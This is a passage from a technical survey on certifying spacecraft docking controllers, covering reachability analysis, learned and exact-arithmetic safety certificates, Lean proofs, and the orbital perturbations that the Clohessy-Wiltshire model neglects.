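1. It looks for another command in the failing cell that keeps the deputy safe. For docking, a simple backup controller that steers towards the chief at 0.15 m/s suggests the command.
2. If no suggested command works, it goes back one step and looks for a change that makes both steps safe. It can go back further if necessary.
3. It collects the requirements from all the failures and searches for one command per cell that satisfies them, preferably close to the original.
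4. It recomputes the affected sets, since a change in one cell can send the deputy into others.

The tool issues a certificate only after it completes a full pass without finding anything to repair. The method can fail if two requirements can only be met by different commands in the same cell, or if the boxes are too loose for any command to pass the check.

All three docking policies passed in the end. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated flights that were safe before the repair.

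| Policy | Safe from the 130 m circle | Safe from the starting box | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 15 min |
| 2 | 95.6% | 100% | 0 | 23 min |
| 3 | 96.0% | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 min |

Policy 3 is the clearest success, since almost a quarter of its flights from the starting box were unsafe before the repair. The repair changed less than 0.001% of the cells, mostly near the chief, and slightly improved the policy's average reward. It stayed small because ReachECO works only on cells that the deputy might enter. Patching every cell from which this policy might break the rule, reachable or not, would add at least 19 times as much circuitry.

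Policy 1 had no unsafe flights in 1,000 simulations but still needed five changes. The changes may have removed violations too rare to appear in those simulations, or they may only have compensated for loose bounds, in which case the original policy was already safe and the changes just made that provable.

Policy 2 passed unchanged, although 4.4% of its flights from the circle were unsafe. Both results can hold because the certificate covers only flights that start in the box. That box has almost twice the volume of the competition's, but it lies entirely above and ahead of the chief and, seen from the chief, spans about 30° of the full circle. Reversing the signs of all positions, velocities and thrusts leaves the CW equations unchanged, but a trained policy need not have the same symmetry, so the proof doesn't carry over to an approach from below and behind. It also doesn't cover a start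 directly ahead of the chief, on its orbit.

ReachECO has not solved the competition's problem either, since its policies are not the competition's network. Its results suggest that training a policy in a form that suits verification may be easier than verifying an arbitrary one. The circuits performed nearly as well here as the competition's network, with rewards before repair between 2.99 and 3.07, compared with 3.10.

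### Safety between control steps

As the section on barrier functions showed, a margin of 0.001 m/s at the control steps is enough to keep the deputy within the speed limit between them. POLAR-Express and ReachECO instead cover the whole second between steps. Kresse and colleagues divide that second into ten segments, compute the exact box at the middle of each, and widen it by the most that any state can change in half a segment. Under full thrust, this adds about 0.004 m/s to each velocity component. That would use up most of the 0.007 m/s margin at the tightest corner of the starting box, so when a check fails, the tool repeats it with 100 segments, which cuts the addition to 0.0004 m/s.

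Kresse and colleagues say they derived this bound with help from generative AI and checked it themselves. The bound is correct, and the proof is short. Let K be the matrix of the dynamics, including the constant thrust. At time s from the middle of a segment, the state has changed by (e^(Ks) − I) times the state at the middle. Replacing every entry of K and of the middle state by its absolute value, and s by half the segment length, cannot make any entry of the change smaller in size.

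The check also affected the repairs. In 21 cases, no suggested command kept the deputy within the limit during the coming second, so ReachECO had to change the command one step earlier.

A proof of docking does not need this extra check. If the tool misses the deputy crossing the docking square between two control steps, it keeps following a deputy that has already arrived, which makes docking harder to prove but does not make the proof wrong.

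### Three attempts that failed in 2024

In 2024, Mandal and colleagues also tried forward, backward and grid-based reachability on their docking policies. None gave the guarantee they wanted, although other methods did. Each kind of reachability has its own difficulty with docking.

A forward analysis has to show that every deputy reaches the docking square, which is 0.7 m wide. The simplest way is to continue until the whole computed set fits inside the square. If deputies start within 5 m of the chief along each axis, the initial set is 10 m wide, so the computed set has to shrink by a factor of 14 in each position coordinate, and only the policy can make it shrink that much. As the braking example showed, a tool that does not track how the command depends on the state can compute a growing set while the real one shrinks.

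The deputies also arrive at different times. Some may cross the square before others reach it, so the whole set may never be inside it at once. ReachECO therefore removes each part of a box as it enters the square, and every deputy has docked once nothing is left.

A backward analysis starts from the docking square and computes the states that lead into it in one step, then the states that lead into those. The deputy covers little more than 0.2 m per second near the chief, so working back to a start 5 m away takes at least 23 steps. Each step requires inverting the network. For a network of piecewise-linear units, the result is a collection of separate pieces, and their number can multiply at every step.

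Approximation is also riskier in this direction. A proof of docking requires every state in the computed set to lead to the square, so the tool has to leave out doubtful states, whereas a forward analysis can safely add them. If the tool leaves out too many, the set stops growing before it covers the starting region.

The grid-based version divides the state space into cells and draws an arrow from each cell to every cell the deputy might be in one second later. If the arrows never form a cycle outside the docking square, the deputy can't stay outside forever, because the number of cells is finite. In the 2024 study, the arrows did form cycles, and refining the grid did not remove them.

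Many cycles in such a grid are artefacts. A deputy that cruises at 0.05 m/s can still be in the same cell a second later if the cells are 0.1 m wide, so the cell gets an arrow to itself. The real deputy leaves after two seconds at most, but the arrows don't record where in the cell it was. Longer cycles arise in the same way when the deputy's progress in each step is smaller than the uncertainty about its position.

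A fine enough grid will usually remove these spurious cycles if every deputy docks within some fixed time, but each halving of the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 16. No grid will remove a cycle that arises because the policy makes the deputy circle or hover somewhere. A cycle that survives several refinements could therefore be either spurious or real.

ReachECO also uses cells but doesn't have this problem. It tracks the box that the deputy occupies within a cell and computes a separate set for each time step. A deputy that spends two seconds in one cell appears as two different boxes, and the second is closer to the exit.

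### What it costs to replace the linear model

Nicole Chan and Sayan Mitra presented a benchmark at the 2017 ARCH workshop with two versions of the same rendezvous mission, one with linear relative motion and one with nonlinear. The controller is switched linear feedback, not a neural network, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the dynamics.

SpaceEx, one of the tools Chan and Mitra used, can check only the linear version of the model because it relies on linear dynamics. Tools for nonlinear dynamics approximate the motion at every step, since they can't move a set exactly with one fixed matrix, and add a bound on the error. That error then passes through the controller and back into the next step.

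Tighter approximations of the reachable set take longer to compute. Akinwande and colleagues measured this on a different problem, a car model whose position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. Their fast method took 12 seconds, while two tighter methods took 88 seconds and produced sets about 3.3 times smaller.

Even in the docking problem, POLAR-Express spent about 30 of its 45 seconds on the dynamics, more than it spent on the network. The deputy's motion was linear, but the tool used its general method for differential equations, and the extra variable for the speed limit made the system nonlinear.

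For a docking from 150 m, a tool can include nonlinear gravity with less computation. The largest term that the CW equations drop is 3n²r²/R, where r is the separation and R is the radius of the chief's orbit. At 150 m it is 10⁻⁸ m/s², which would move the deputy about 4 mm if it acted for 850 seconds without correction. The tool can keep the linear model and add an unknown acceleration slightly larger than this term at each step, to cover the smaller terms as well. This would be almost as fast as the linear computation, and the result would hold for both models. ReachECO's policies might pass such a test with few changes, though Kresse and colleagues did not try it.

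### Forty seconds, a docking and all time

A proof for a fixed number of steps covers only those steps. In the 2023 problem, a deputy that flies at the speed limit from the nearest starting point is still 5 m from the chief after 120 seconds. The proof therefore stops before the last part of the approach, where the speed limit is lowest.

Short proofs can be joined. If the computed set after 40 seconds lies inside the starting set of a second 40-second proof for the same policy, the two proofs cover 80 seconds. Nobody can extend the competition's problem this way yet, because nobody has the first 40-second proof.

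If the reachable set after some step lies inside the set from the step before, the policy is safe for all time, because every later state lies in a set that has already passed the check. Kresse and colleagues obtained such results for a car following another at a safe distance, a task with no natural end. A policy that holds a deputy at a fixed point near the chief would need the same kind of proof.

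A docking policy doesn't settle into such a set. ReachECO's proof ends when the last box enters the docking square, which shows that the deputy arrives (liveness) and obeys the speed limit until then (safety). The deputy can enter the square at up to 0.2 m/s, so if the docking mechanism fails to catch it, it can coast out of the other side within a few seconds. The proof does not cover what the policy does after that.

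## Certificates that the controller docks without breaking the limit

A reachable-set proof follows the deputy all the way to the chief, so its errors can build up over hundreds of steps. A certificate V reduces the problem to a single step, because it is enough to show that V falls by some minimum amount at each step. The hard part is finding such a V.

### Three conditions and a short proof

Mandal and colleagues use a *reach-while-avoid certificate*, which covers safety and liveness together. It has two thresholds, β and a larger one, α, and a positive number ε. The function V must meet three conditions:

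1. At every starting state, V is at most β.
2. At every unsafe state, V is at least α.
3. From every state outside the docking region where V is at most β, V falls by at least ε in one step.

V must also have a lower bound, m.

Suppose the deputy starts with V at most β. By condition 3, V falls at every step until the deputy docks, so it never rises above β. Every unsafe state has V at least α, which is larger than β, so the deputy never enters one. After t steps without docking, V is at most β − tε. Since V can't drop below m, the deputy must dock within about (β − m)/ε steps.

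In this task, the unsafe states are those above the speed limit and those more than 1 m outside the square of starting positions. Avoiding the latter keeps the deputy in a bounded region, where a continuous V has a lower bound. Condition 3 does not apply inside the docking region, so the proof, like ReachECO's, covers the deputy's motion only until it arrives there.

### One step as a solver query

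The conditions apply to one step at a time, so a verifier needs only one copy of the policy network, instead of the 50 it would need to follow a typical 50-step docking directly.

The verifier checks condition 3 by searching for a counterexample, which is a state outside the docking region where V is at most β and from which V does not fall by ε. If none exists, the condition holds.

Both the policy and the certificate are networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear in each of two cases. Once we choose a case for every unit, the thrust is a linear function of the state. Clipping the thrust to 1 N adds three cases per axis. The CW update is linear too, so within each combination of cases, a counterexample must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can find a solution or show that none exists.

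The policy has two hidden layers of 20 units, and the certificate has two of 30. The query includes the certificate twice, once for the current state and once for the next, so it contains 160 ReLU units. Each unit is either active or inactive, which gives up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Marabou, the neural-network verifier that Mandal and colleagues use, avoids checking most of them by bounding each unit's input. If a unit's input is positive throughout a region, Marabou only has to consider the active case there.

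The speed limit and the docking circle are curved, so they need linear replacements. Mandal and colleagues estimate a vector's length by projecting it onto N evenly spaced directions and taking the largest result, which is a lower bound on the true length. Dividing it by cos(π/N) gives an upper bound. They count a state as unsafe if the upper bound on its speed is at least 0.2 m/s plus 2n times the lower bound on its distance. This can exclude a few safe states but never admits an unsafe one.

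Mandal and colleagues use 400 directions in their companion paper, so the two bounds differ by only 0.003%. The square that replaces the docking circle is a much coarser approximation, with 62% of the circle's area, but it is also conservative.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

Ordinary training produced policies that docked easily but did not reliably obey the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues simulated 4,000 flights with each of their seven network sizes. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units docked every time but kept to the limit in only 5% of flights. One with two layers of 64 docked and kept to the limit every time, but one with two layers of 200 kept to the limit in only 92% of flights.

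They also changed the training to make verification easier. The original policy receives its speed and the current speed limit as inputs, and they removed both because neither is a linear function of the state. They rewarded progress in the Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|, instead of the straight-line distance. After PPO training, they ran the following loop:

1. Train the policy and the certificate together on sampled states. The loss measures how far the samples are from meeting conditions 1 and 3, and training continues until it reaches zero.
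2. Use Marabou to search for counterexamples among all the relevant states.
3. If Marabou finds one, add points near it to the training data and return to the first step.

The loop succeeds when Marabou finds no counterexample, and it stops after 12 hours if it hasn't succeeded. Adding several nearby points makes the networks more likely to correct the whole neighbourhood instead of a single point.

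Mandal and colleagues use a simple test to set V by hand to −10 for every state in the docking region and 1.2 for every unsafe state. The network supplies V only for the other states. With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, condition 2 therefore holds without training.

Without this *filter*, the loop succeeded in one of 25 attempts, which was for starts within 1 m of the chief along each axis. With it, 12 of 25 succeeded: all ten attempts for 1 m and 2 m, and two of the five for 3 m. All the attempts for 4 m and 5 m ran out of time.

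### Five certificates in a chain

To cover more distant starts, Mandal and colleagues link several certificates, each with its own policy. The first policy docks from within 3 m. The second starts from within 5 m and aims to reach either the docking square or any state where the first certificate's value is at most β. The first certificate guarantees docking from such a state, so the deputy can switch to the first policy. A third policy brings the deputy into the region of the second, and so on.

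| Stage | Starts within, per axis | Successful attempts | Fastest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m | 2 of 5 | 1.0 h |
| 2 | 5 m | 5 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| 3 | 7 m | 5 of 5 | 2.5 h |
| 4 | 9 m | 5 of 5 | 3.6 h |
| 5 | 11 m | 5 of 5 | 5.7 h |

The total times include only the fastest of the five attempts at each stage. If the last stage takes its average time instead, the whole chain takes 7.7 hours.

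The chain proves that a neural controller docks and obeys the speed limit, which few results on this task do. But it covers much less than the standard task, in which the deputy starts up to 150 m away. The corners of the 11 m square are 15.6 m from the chief, and the square has 0.7% of the area of a circle with a 150 m radius. At 2 m per stage, reaching 150 m would take about 70 more stages, each covering a larger ring than the last. The speed limit varies only from 0.20 to 0.23 m/s inside the square, so the proofs barely test the distance-dependent part of the rule.

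The starting velocities are even more restricted. The main text describes the starts by position alone, but the appendix sets their velocity to exactly zero. The ARCH-COMP benchmark allows up to 0.28 m/s along each axis. The proof applies to any state where V is at most β, including the moving states the deputy passes through on its way in. Mandal and colleagues don't report how fast a deputy can be moving and still be covered. This should be fairly easy to find out, because checking the value of V requires only the certificate network.

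The guarantee of docking "eventually" also gives only a weak time limit. Marabou verified only that V falls by at least ε = 10⁻⁷ per step. If V has to fall by one unit, the proof allows ten million steps, or 116 days, although simulated dockings from similar distances took about a minute. The training loss used a target of 10⁻⁴ per step, so V may actually fall much faster. If Marabou could verify that rate, the limit would be less than three hours.

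The verified controller differs from the original docking policy because the loop changes the policy's weights whenever it retrains. The final system consists of five separate policies with about 2,800 weights and biases in total, compared with about 67,600 in the competition's network. The deputy must also carry the certificate networks for the inner stages, because it uses their values to decide when to switch policies.

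Hobbs and colleagues, describing the US Air Force Research Laboratory's spacecraft autonomy programme, STARS, judge that such verification is limited to small networks and simple dynamics. The chain fits this judgement, with tiny policies and linear dynamics. ReachECO has since handled longer approaches, but it also relies on linear dynamics and on policies suited to verification.

### Getting closer or slowing down

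In the companion paper, Mandal and colleagues try to prove docking without a learned certificate. They use *k-induction*, which checks what happens over k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state. A natural property to check would be that the deputy gets closer to the chief every k steps, but this is false when the deputy starts out moving away. They therefore check a weaker property, that after k steps at least one of two quantities has fallen by more than ε:

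- the Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|
- the Manhattan speed, |vx| + |vy|

The original network, with 256 units per layer, failed this check in many regions for every value of k tried. In one counterexample, the deputy started less than a metre from the chief, almost at rest, and moved steadily away for many steps before turning back. These failures led to the changes in the reward and the network described above.

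They then checked the smaller network for positions within 25 m and velocities within 0.2 m/s along each axis. They started with 25 regions and split any that took too long, ending with 71. The property held in all of them, for values of k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took more than an hour. The regions near the chief were the hardest.

The result does not prove that the deputy docks. Speed cannot be negative, so it cannot keep falling by ε forever, and the distance must fall at some point. But the distance may fall only slightly and then rise again. For example, a deputy could swing repeatedly between 4 m and 5 m from the chief, moving fastest at its closest point. Its distance falls on the way in and its speed falls on the way out, so it satisfies the property forever without docking.

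Mandal and colleagues acknowledge the gap and propose a second property to close it. Once the deputy has started to approach, its distance must fall by at least ε within some number of steps. They leave the proof to future work.

Even together, the two properties as written would not be enough for a proof. The swinging deputy also satisfies the second one, as long as its last step inward is longer than ε, and neither property limits how far the deputy can move away between approaches. A complete proof needs a single quantity that always falls, such as the distance plus a suitable multiple of the speed. If distance and speed fall alternately, each can regain what it lost while the other falls. The function V solves this problem because training can find a combination of position and velocity that always decreases.

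The result has a second gap at the edge of the checked region. A deputy 25 m away and moving outwards at 0.2 m/s leaves the region within a second, and the result does not cover what it does outside. The reach-while-avoid certificates do not have this gap because they treat states that are too far away as unsafe.

Mandal and colleagues also tried polar coordinates, which simplify the property because the straight-line distance is one of the variables. However, the CW equations are nonlinear in those coordinates, and the linear approximations became too complex to verify.

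### A learned certificate without a solver

Some researchers train a certificate but test it only on samples. In *Learning-Based Stable Optimal Guidance for Spacecraft Close-Proximity Operations*, Wang, Armellin and colleagues (2025) train a network to guide a 30 kg spacecraft to a target under the planar CW equations. Their certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always decreasing along the spacecraft's path. Such a function proves that the spacecraft converges to the target, but not that it stays within a speed limit.

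The spacecraft has 2.5 mN of thrust, so its acceleration is a thousandth of the standard deputy's. At the nominal start, 500 m above and 500 m behind the target, the tidal acceleration is 22 times the acceleration its thrusters can produce. The flight takes more than two orbits. Orbital mechanics therefore matters far more than in a one-minute docking.

The spacecraft always thrusts in the direction that reduces V fastest. The decay condition is dV/dt ≤ −γV, where γ is a positive rate that the network also supplies. For each state, a formula gives the smallest fraction of full thrust that satisfies this condition. The thrusters are strong enough if this fraction is at most 1. Training penalises the network at sampled states where the fraction exceeds 1 and rewards it for agreeing with precomputed optimal trajectories.

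In one simulated flight from outside the nominal starting position, the fraction never exceeded 0.924, so the condition held throughout. The spacecraft was about 6 m from the target at the end of the planned flight time. This is good guidance for a long approach, but the standard task's docking circle has a radius of only 0.5 m. The thrust direction also fluctuated rapidly near the target.

The form of V is a more fundamental problem. Wang and colleagues set V = (φ(s) − φ(target))², where φ is a single output of the network. This makes V zero at the target and never negative, but it doesn't ensure that V is positive everywhere else. If φ is above its target value in some states and below it in others, a path can connect the two groups without passing through the target. Somewhere on that path φ must equal its target value, so V is zero even though the spacecraft has not arrived. To prevent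 this, φ must have its unique minimum or maximum at the target, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

### Certificates checked in exact arithmetic

Certificates are much easier to find and check if the controller is linear. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers whose thrust acceleration is Ks, where K is a fixed matrix of gains and s is the state. The certificate is V = sᵀPs, with P = LLᵀ, which makes V positive everywhere except at the target state. A search proposes K and L together, and a separate checker accepts or rejects each pair. On the docking task, language models supply about one in eight of the proposals, and random mutation supplies the rest. The language models are not used during flight.

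Each step of the closed loop multiplies the state s by a fixed matrix M, so V becomes sᵀMᵀPMs after one step. If ρP − MᵀPM is positive definite, each step from any state except the target reduces V to less than ρ times its previous value. The checker factorises this 4 × 4 matrix using exact fractions and confirms that four numbers from the factorisation are positive. This takes milliseconds and involves no rounding, whereas Marabou's proofs depend on floating-point calculations.

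If V falls by a constant factor ρ at each step, the proof also limits how long docking can take. After N steps, V is at most ρᴺ times its starting value, and a small enough V means that the deputy is close to the chief and almost at rest. In one typical design, ρ is 0.772, and the proof guarantees that the deputy is within 2 cm and 2 cm/s of the target after 38 one-second steps.

To prove that the deputy obeys the speed limit, the checker uses a function h that is non-negative only where the limit holds. If, for some positive λ, h + λV is at least 0.04 in every state, then h is non-negative wherever λV is at most 0.04. Those states form an ellipsoid around the target state. V never rises, so a deputy that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there and obeys the limit at every later step, including after it arrives.

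Unlike in the standard task, the deputy starts only 1.1 to 1.3 m from the chief. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus 0.5 times the distance, so it rises with distance more than 200 times as steeply as the standard limit. At 1.2 m, the limit is 0.8 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s under the standard rule.

A linear controller would probably be slow on the full task. Its speed is roughly proportional to distance, so staying within 0.51 m/s at 150 m limits it to 0.0034 m/s per metre of distance. Getting from 150 m to the docking circle would take about 28 minutes, compared with 7.5 minutes at the speed limit.

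Jain and colleagues ran each search method 20 times. The table gives the median docking time that each could guarantee.

| Source of proposals | Guaranteed docking time, in steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with random mutation | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra with random mutation | 38.5 |
| Classical optimiser for controller and certificate | 40 |
| Standard classical synthesis | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with random mutation | 68.5 |
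| gpt-oss-120b with random mutation | 95 |
| Random mutation alone | 152 |

The two best language models beat standard synthesis in every run but showed no clear advantage over the classical optimiser, which chooses the certificate to minimise the guaranteed docking time. So most of the gain over standard methods seems to come from optimising the certificate along with the controller, which doesn't require a language model.

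The timing of the check mattered more. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues ranked designs by simulated performance and compared two searches. The first reserved half of the retained places for certified designs, and 515 of its 10,120 new designs passed the check. The second kept designs by performance alone, and none passed. They then searched for new certificates for the 9,399 designs from the second search that passed a basic stability test, and found only two. Many of the other designs may still be safe, but this result, like those of Mandal and colleagues and ReachECO, suggests that designers should include verification from the start.

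For the best run of each method, a program also writes a proof for Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every logical step. A second Lean proof confirms that the numbers in the certificate match the stated CW model and gains. Lean can't check whether that model describes the spacecraft or whether the theorem expresses the right requirement.

The software around such a proof also needs testing. An early version of the audit accepted a proof of a false statement because a proof file could print a fake report of its assumptions. Rounding also made one calculated docking time one step too short. Jain and colleagues corrected the audit and now check every reported docking time in exact arithmetic.

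### Adding a thrust limit

The original search put no limit on thrust, so its guarantees hold only if the thrusters can deliver whatever the controller commands. Jain and colleagues later added a limit of 0.2 m/s² along each axis, which is 2.4 times the standard deputy's acceleration.

With the limit, each of the two thrusters can be at its lower bound, within its range or at its upper bound, so the closed loop has nine cases. The Lean proof covers each one separately. V is guaranteed to decrease only inside an ellipsoid, so the proof also shows that the deputy stays inside it.

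Their first theorem of this kind guarantees that a controller they designed by hand docks within 641 steps. They then tried the best docking designs from the searches and found certificates for 11 of 12. The guaranteed docking times for these 11 were 1.0 to 2.2 times that of the hand-designed controller. They found no suitable certificate for the remaining design, which came from the classical optimiser.

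These theorems prove that the deputy docks with limited thrust, but not that it stays within the speed limit. The ellipsoid for the hand-designed controller includes a state in which the deputy passes the chief at 0.75 m/s, where the limit is 0.2 m/s. The speed-limit proofs assume unlimited thrust. Neither set of proofs establishes docking within both limits, which Mandal and colleagues prove for their chain.

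### When the update changes

All these linear designs use Euler steps, in which thrust affects position only after a one-step delay. Jain and colleagues rechecked 12 docking designs and 12 pursuit designs with the exact zero-order-hold update, again using exact arithmetic but without generating Lean proofs. All 24 designs kept a certificate, and the guaranteed docking times were between 0.78 and 1.08 times their previous values.

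The pursuit designs changed much more. In that task, the deputy has to stay close to a target that can accelerate at up to 0.01 m/s² in any direction. The certificate guarantees that, however the target maneuvers within that limit, V one step later is at most ρV + δ, where δ accounts for the target's worst-case acceleration. Over time V settles at or below δ/(1 − ρ), which gives a radius within which the deputy eventually remains.

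With Euler steps, GPT-6 Astra's designs had the smallest guaranteed radius. Under zero-order hold, the radii of the six designs that were tightest with Euler steps, including Astra's, grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7, while the radii of the other six grew by factors of only 1.04 to 1.55. In simulations with an evading target, the six that were tightest with Euler steps also ended up farther from the target than the others.

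The search chose gains that work unusually well with the Euler model's delay, which real thrusters don't have. For example, one of the designs with the best Euler radius commands an acceleration of about −0.75 times the position error minus 1.75 times the velocity error. Along one axis, if we ignore the small orbital terms, the slowest part of the error shrinks to 0.25 of its size at each Euler step, but only to 0.68 with the exact update. After five steps, 14% of that part remains with the exact update, compared with 0.1% with Euler, so the deputy recovers much more slowly from each move the target makes.

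## Eccentric orbits, perturbations and nonlinear relative motion

A change in the one-second update tripled the error of some certified designs. The physical model behind the update is also only approximate. Real orbits are slightly elliptical, gravity does not vary linearly with distance, the Earth bulges at the equator, and thin air slows both spacecraft. These effects are far weaker than the standard deputy's thrusters, so they hardly matter while the deputy is braking, but during a long coast they can move it by tens of metres per orbit.

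### An elliptical orbit makes the coefficients vary

An orbit's *eccentricity*, e, measures its departure from a circle. The chief's distance from the Earth's centre ranges from a(1 − e) at *perigee*, the lowest point, to a(1 + e) at the highest, where the *semi-major axis*, a, is the average of the two. With e = 0.01 and the standard task's value of a, 7,230 km, the distance varies by 72 km either way.

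Hill's frame then turns at a changing rate ω, fastest at perigee, and the chief's distance R changes too. The equations of motion become

dvx/dt = (ω² + 2μ/R³)x + (dω/dt)y + 2ω·vy + ax

dvy/dt = −(dω/dt)x + (ω² − μ/R³)y − 2ω·vx + ay

dvz/dt = −(μ/R³)z + az

On a circular orbit, ω = n, μ/R³ = n² and dω/dt = 0, so the equations reduce to the CW equations. On an elliptical orbit, the equations are still linear, but their coefficients vary with time. At perigee, for small e, the coefficient of the tidal term rises from 3n² to (3 + 10e)n² and the rotation rate rises from n to (1 + 2e)n.

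In the 1960s, Tschauner and Hempel found a simpler form. They replaced time with the chief's angle from perigee, ν, and multiplied all three coordinates by ρ = 1 + e·cos ν. With primes for rates of change with respect to ν, unpowered motion obeys

x″ = 3x/ρ + 2y′, y″ = −2x′, z″ = −z

Only one coefficient still varies. In 2002, Yamanaka and Ankersen published a convenient solution, a matrix that converts the state at one time into the state at any later time. Engineers can therefore compute an exact linear update, but its matrix depends on both the chief's position in its orbit and the length of the step.

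This means a proof can no longer reuse one map for all steps, and a one-step certificate check covers only one orbital position. ReachECO's proofs cover 850 seconds of docking, which spans 50° of the orbit, so a proof that starts at perigee does not cover a docking that starts elsewhere.

Eccentricity also invalidates the condition for a closed coast ellipse, vy + 2nx = 0, because vy + 2nx no longer stays constant. The Tschauner-Hempel equations have a similar constant, y′ + 2x in scaled coordinates, but setting it to zero does not stop the drift.

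### Curved gravity, the equatorial bulge and drag

The first gravity terms that the CW equations drop are

−(3n²/R)(x² − y²/2 − z²/2) along x, (3n²/R)xy along y and (3n²/R)xz along z

The second-order gravity terms that the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations omit are at most about 3n²r²/R, where n is the mean motion, r is the separation and R is the orbit radius. This is 4 × 10⁻⁹ m/s² at 100 m. The terms grow with the square of the separation, so they are 10,000 times larger at 10 km. They make the one-second update slightly nonlinear, so it no longer maps a box of states to an exact slanted box.

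The Earth's equatorial bulge changes gravity by about 0.1% in low orbit. Most of this affects both spacecraft equally, and the difference at 100 m is at most about 10⁻⁶ m/s². Schweighart and Sedwick's model, also from 2002, averages this difference over an orbit. The planar equations keep their form, with 2nκ in place of 2n in the Coriolis terms and (5κ² − 2)n² in place of 3n² in the tidal term. The correction is

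κ² = 1 + s, with s = (3J₂Rₑ²/8R²)(1 + 3·cos 2i)

where J₂ = 0.00108 describes the bulge, Rₑ is the Earth's equatorial radius and i is the orbit's tilt from the equator. For the standard orbit, s lies between −0.0006 and 0.0013.

The corrected coefficients are constant, so engineers can repeat most planar CW proofs with the new numbers. But averaging removes the variation within each orbit, so a strict proof needs a bound on that variation.

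Cross-track motion is harder to correct. If the two orbital planes differ slightly in inclination, Earth's equatorial bulge rotates them at different rates. For a cross-track amplitude of 100 m, the standard averaged formulas predict that the amplitude changes by up to 0.8 m per orbit and that the along-track position drifts by up to 2.8 m per orbit. The in-plane motion then depends on the cross-track motion z.

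Drag affects the relative motion only when it decelerates the two spacecraft differently. It decelerates a light deputy with a large surface more than a compact chief, even at zero separation. The deputy then sinks into a lower, faster orbit and moves ahead of the chief by a distance that grows with the square of time.

The table compares these effects for a deputy that starts 100 m above the chief, on a path that the CW equations predict is a closed ellipse. The drag estimates are based on a difference of 0.01 m²/kg between the two spacecraft in drag coefficient times area divided by mass, and on typical air densities of 10⁻¹⁴ kg/m³ at 850 km and 3 × 10⁻¹² kg/m³ at 400 km. Solar activity can change these densities by a factor of ten.

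| Neglected effect | Typical largest acceleration, m/s² | Drift in the first orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity of 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 57 m |
| Eccentricity of 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 m |
| Equatorial bulge, averaged model | 10⁻⁶ | up to 2.4 m |
| Differential drag at 400 km | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 41 m |
| Differential drag at 850 km | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 m |
| Second-order gravity | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.013 m |

The size of a perturbing acceleration is a poor predictor of the drift it causes. Drag at 400 km altitude is ten times weaker than the effect of an eccentricity of 0.01, but it causes almost as much drift because it always acts in the same direction, while the accelerations from eccentricity change direction during the orbit and largely cancel. After ten orbits at this altitude, drag would have moved the deputy about 4 km.

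### The drift from orbital energy

The eccentricity and second-order gravity rows both follow from a short calculation. A spacecraft's orbital energy per kilogram is v²/2 − μ/r, where v is its speed and r is its distance from the Earth's centre. This equals −μ/(2a), so the energy determines the semi-major axis a, which determines the orbital period. If the deputy's semi-major axis exceeds the chief's by δa, the deputy falls behind by 3π·δa each orbit.

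First take an elliptical orbit with the chief at perigee. The deputy is x0 above it and has the CW drift-free velocity, −2n·x0. To first order in e, three contributions make up the difference in energy between the two spacecraft:

- (1 + 2e)n²a·x0, because the deputy is higher
- (1 + 3e)n²a·x0, because the frame's rotation carries a higher point along faster
- −(2 + 2e)n²a·x0, because the deputy moves backwards within the frame

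On a circular orbit the three energy terms add up to zero, which is why the CW condition works. Here they add up to 3e·n²a·x0. A change of δa in the semi-major axis changes the energy by n²a·δa/2, so δa = 6e·x0 and the drift is 18πe·x0 per orbit. With e = 0.01 and x0 = 100 m, the deputy's semi-major axis is 6 m too large, and the deputy falls 57 m behind each orbit.

Now take a circular orbit with exact gravity. The deputy's speed in a non-rotating frame is n(R − x0), so its energy is

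n²(R − x0)²/2 − n²R³/(R + x0) ≈ −(n²R²/2)(1 + x0²/R²)

The deputy's energy is slightly less than the chief's, so its semi-major axis differs from the chief's by δa = −x0²/R. The deputy moves ahead by 3πx0²/R per orbit, which is 1.3 cm for x0 = 100 m and 130 m for x0 = 10 km.

With e = 0.01, eccentricity causes over 4,000 times as much drift as the curvature of gravity at a separation of 100 m, and the two formulas give equal drifts only at 434 km. At shorter separations, a model with exact gravity and a circular orbit therefore corrects the smaller error, even though it may look more realistic than the CW equations. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such a model for a rendezvous that starts within 50 m of the target along each axis.

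The 57 m result also depends on the initial conditions. If the chief starts at apogee instead of perigee, the deputy moves 57 m ahead. If the operator uses the frame's actual rotation rate at perigee instead of n in the CW condition, the deputy moves about 19 m ahead.

The correct velocity at perigee is

vy0 = −n(2 + e)·x0/√((1 + e)(1 − e)³)

It differs from the CW value by 3 mm/s, which the standard deputy can supply with 0.04 seconds of full thrust. The correction therefore uses almost no fuel, but the monitor needs the eccentricity and the chief's position in its orbit. More generally, a monitor can require the two spacecraft to have equal orbital energy. Without the bulge and drag, this stops the drift for any eccentricity and any separation.

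### Braking for seconds and coasting for orbits

For a deputy that obeys the speed limit within 150 m of the chief, on an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.01, the neglected accelerations, including those from the bulge and drag at 400 km, total less than 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s². This is 0.06% of the thrust available along one axis. Thruster errors are likely to be larger. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* allows for an error of 0.2% of maximum thrust, which would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ m/s² for the standard deputy.

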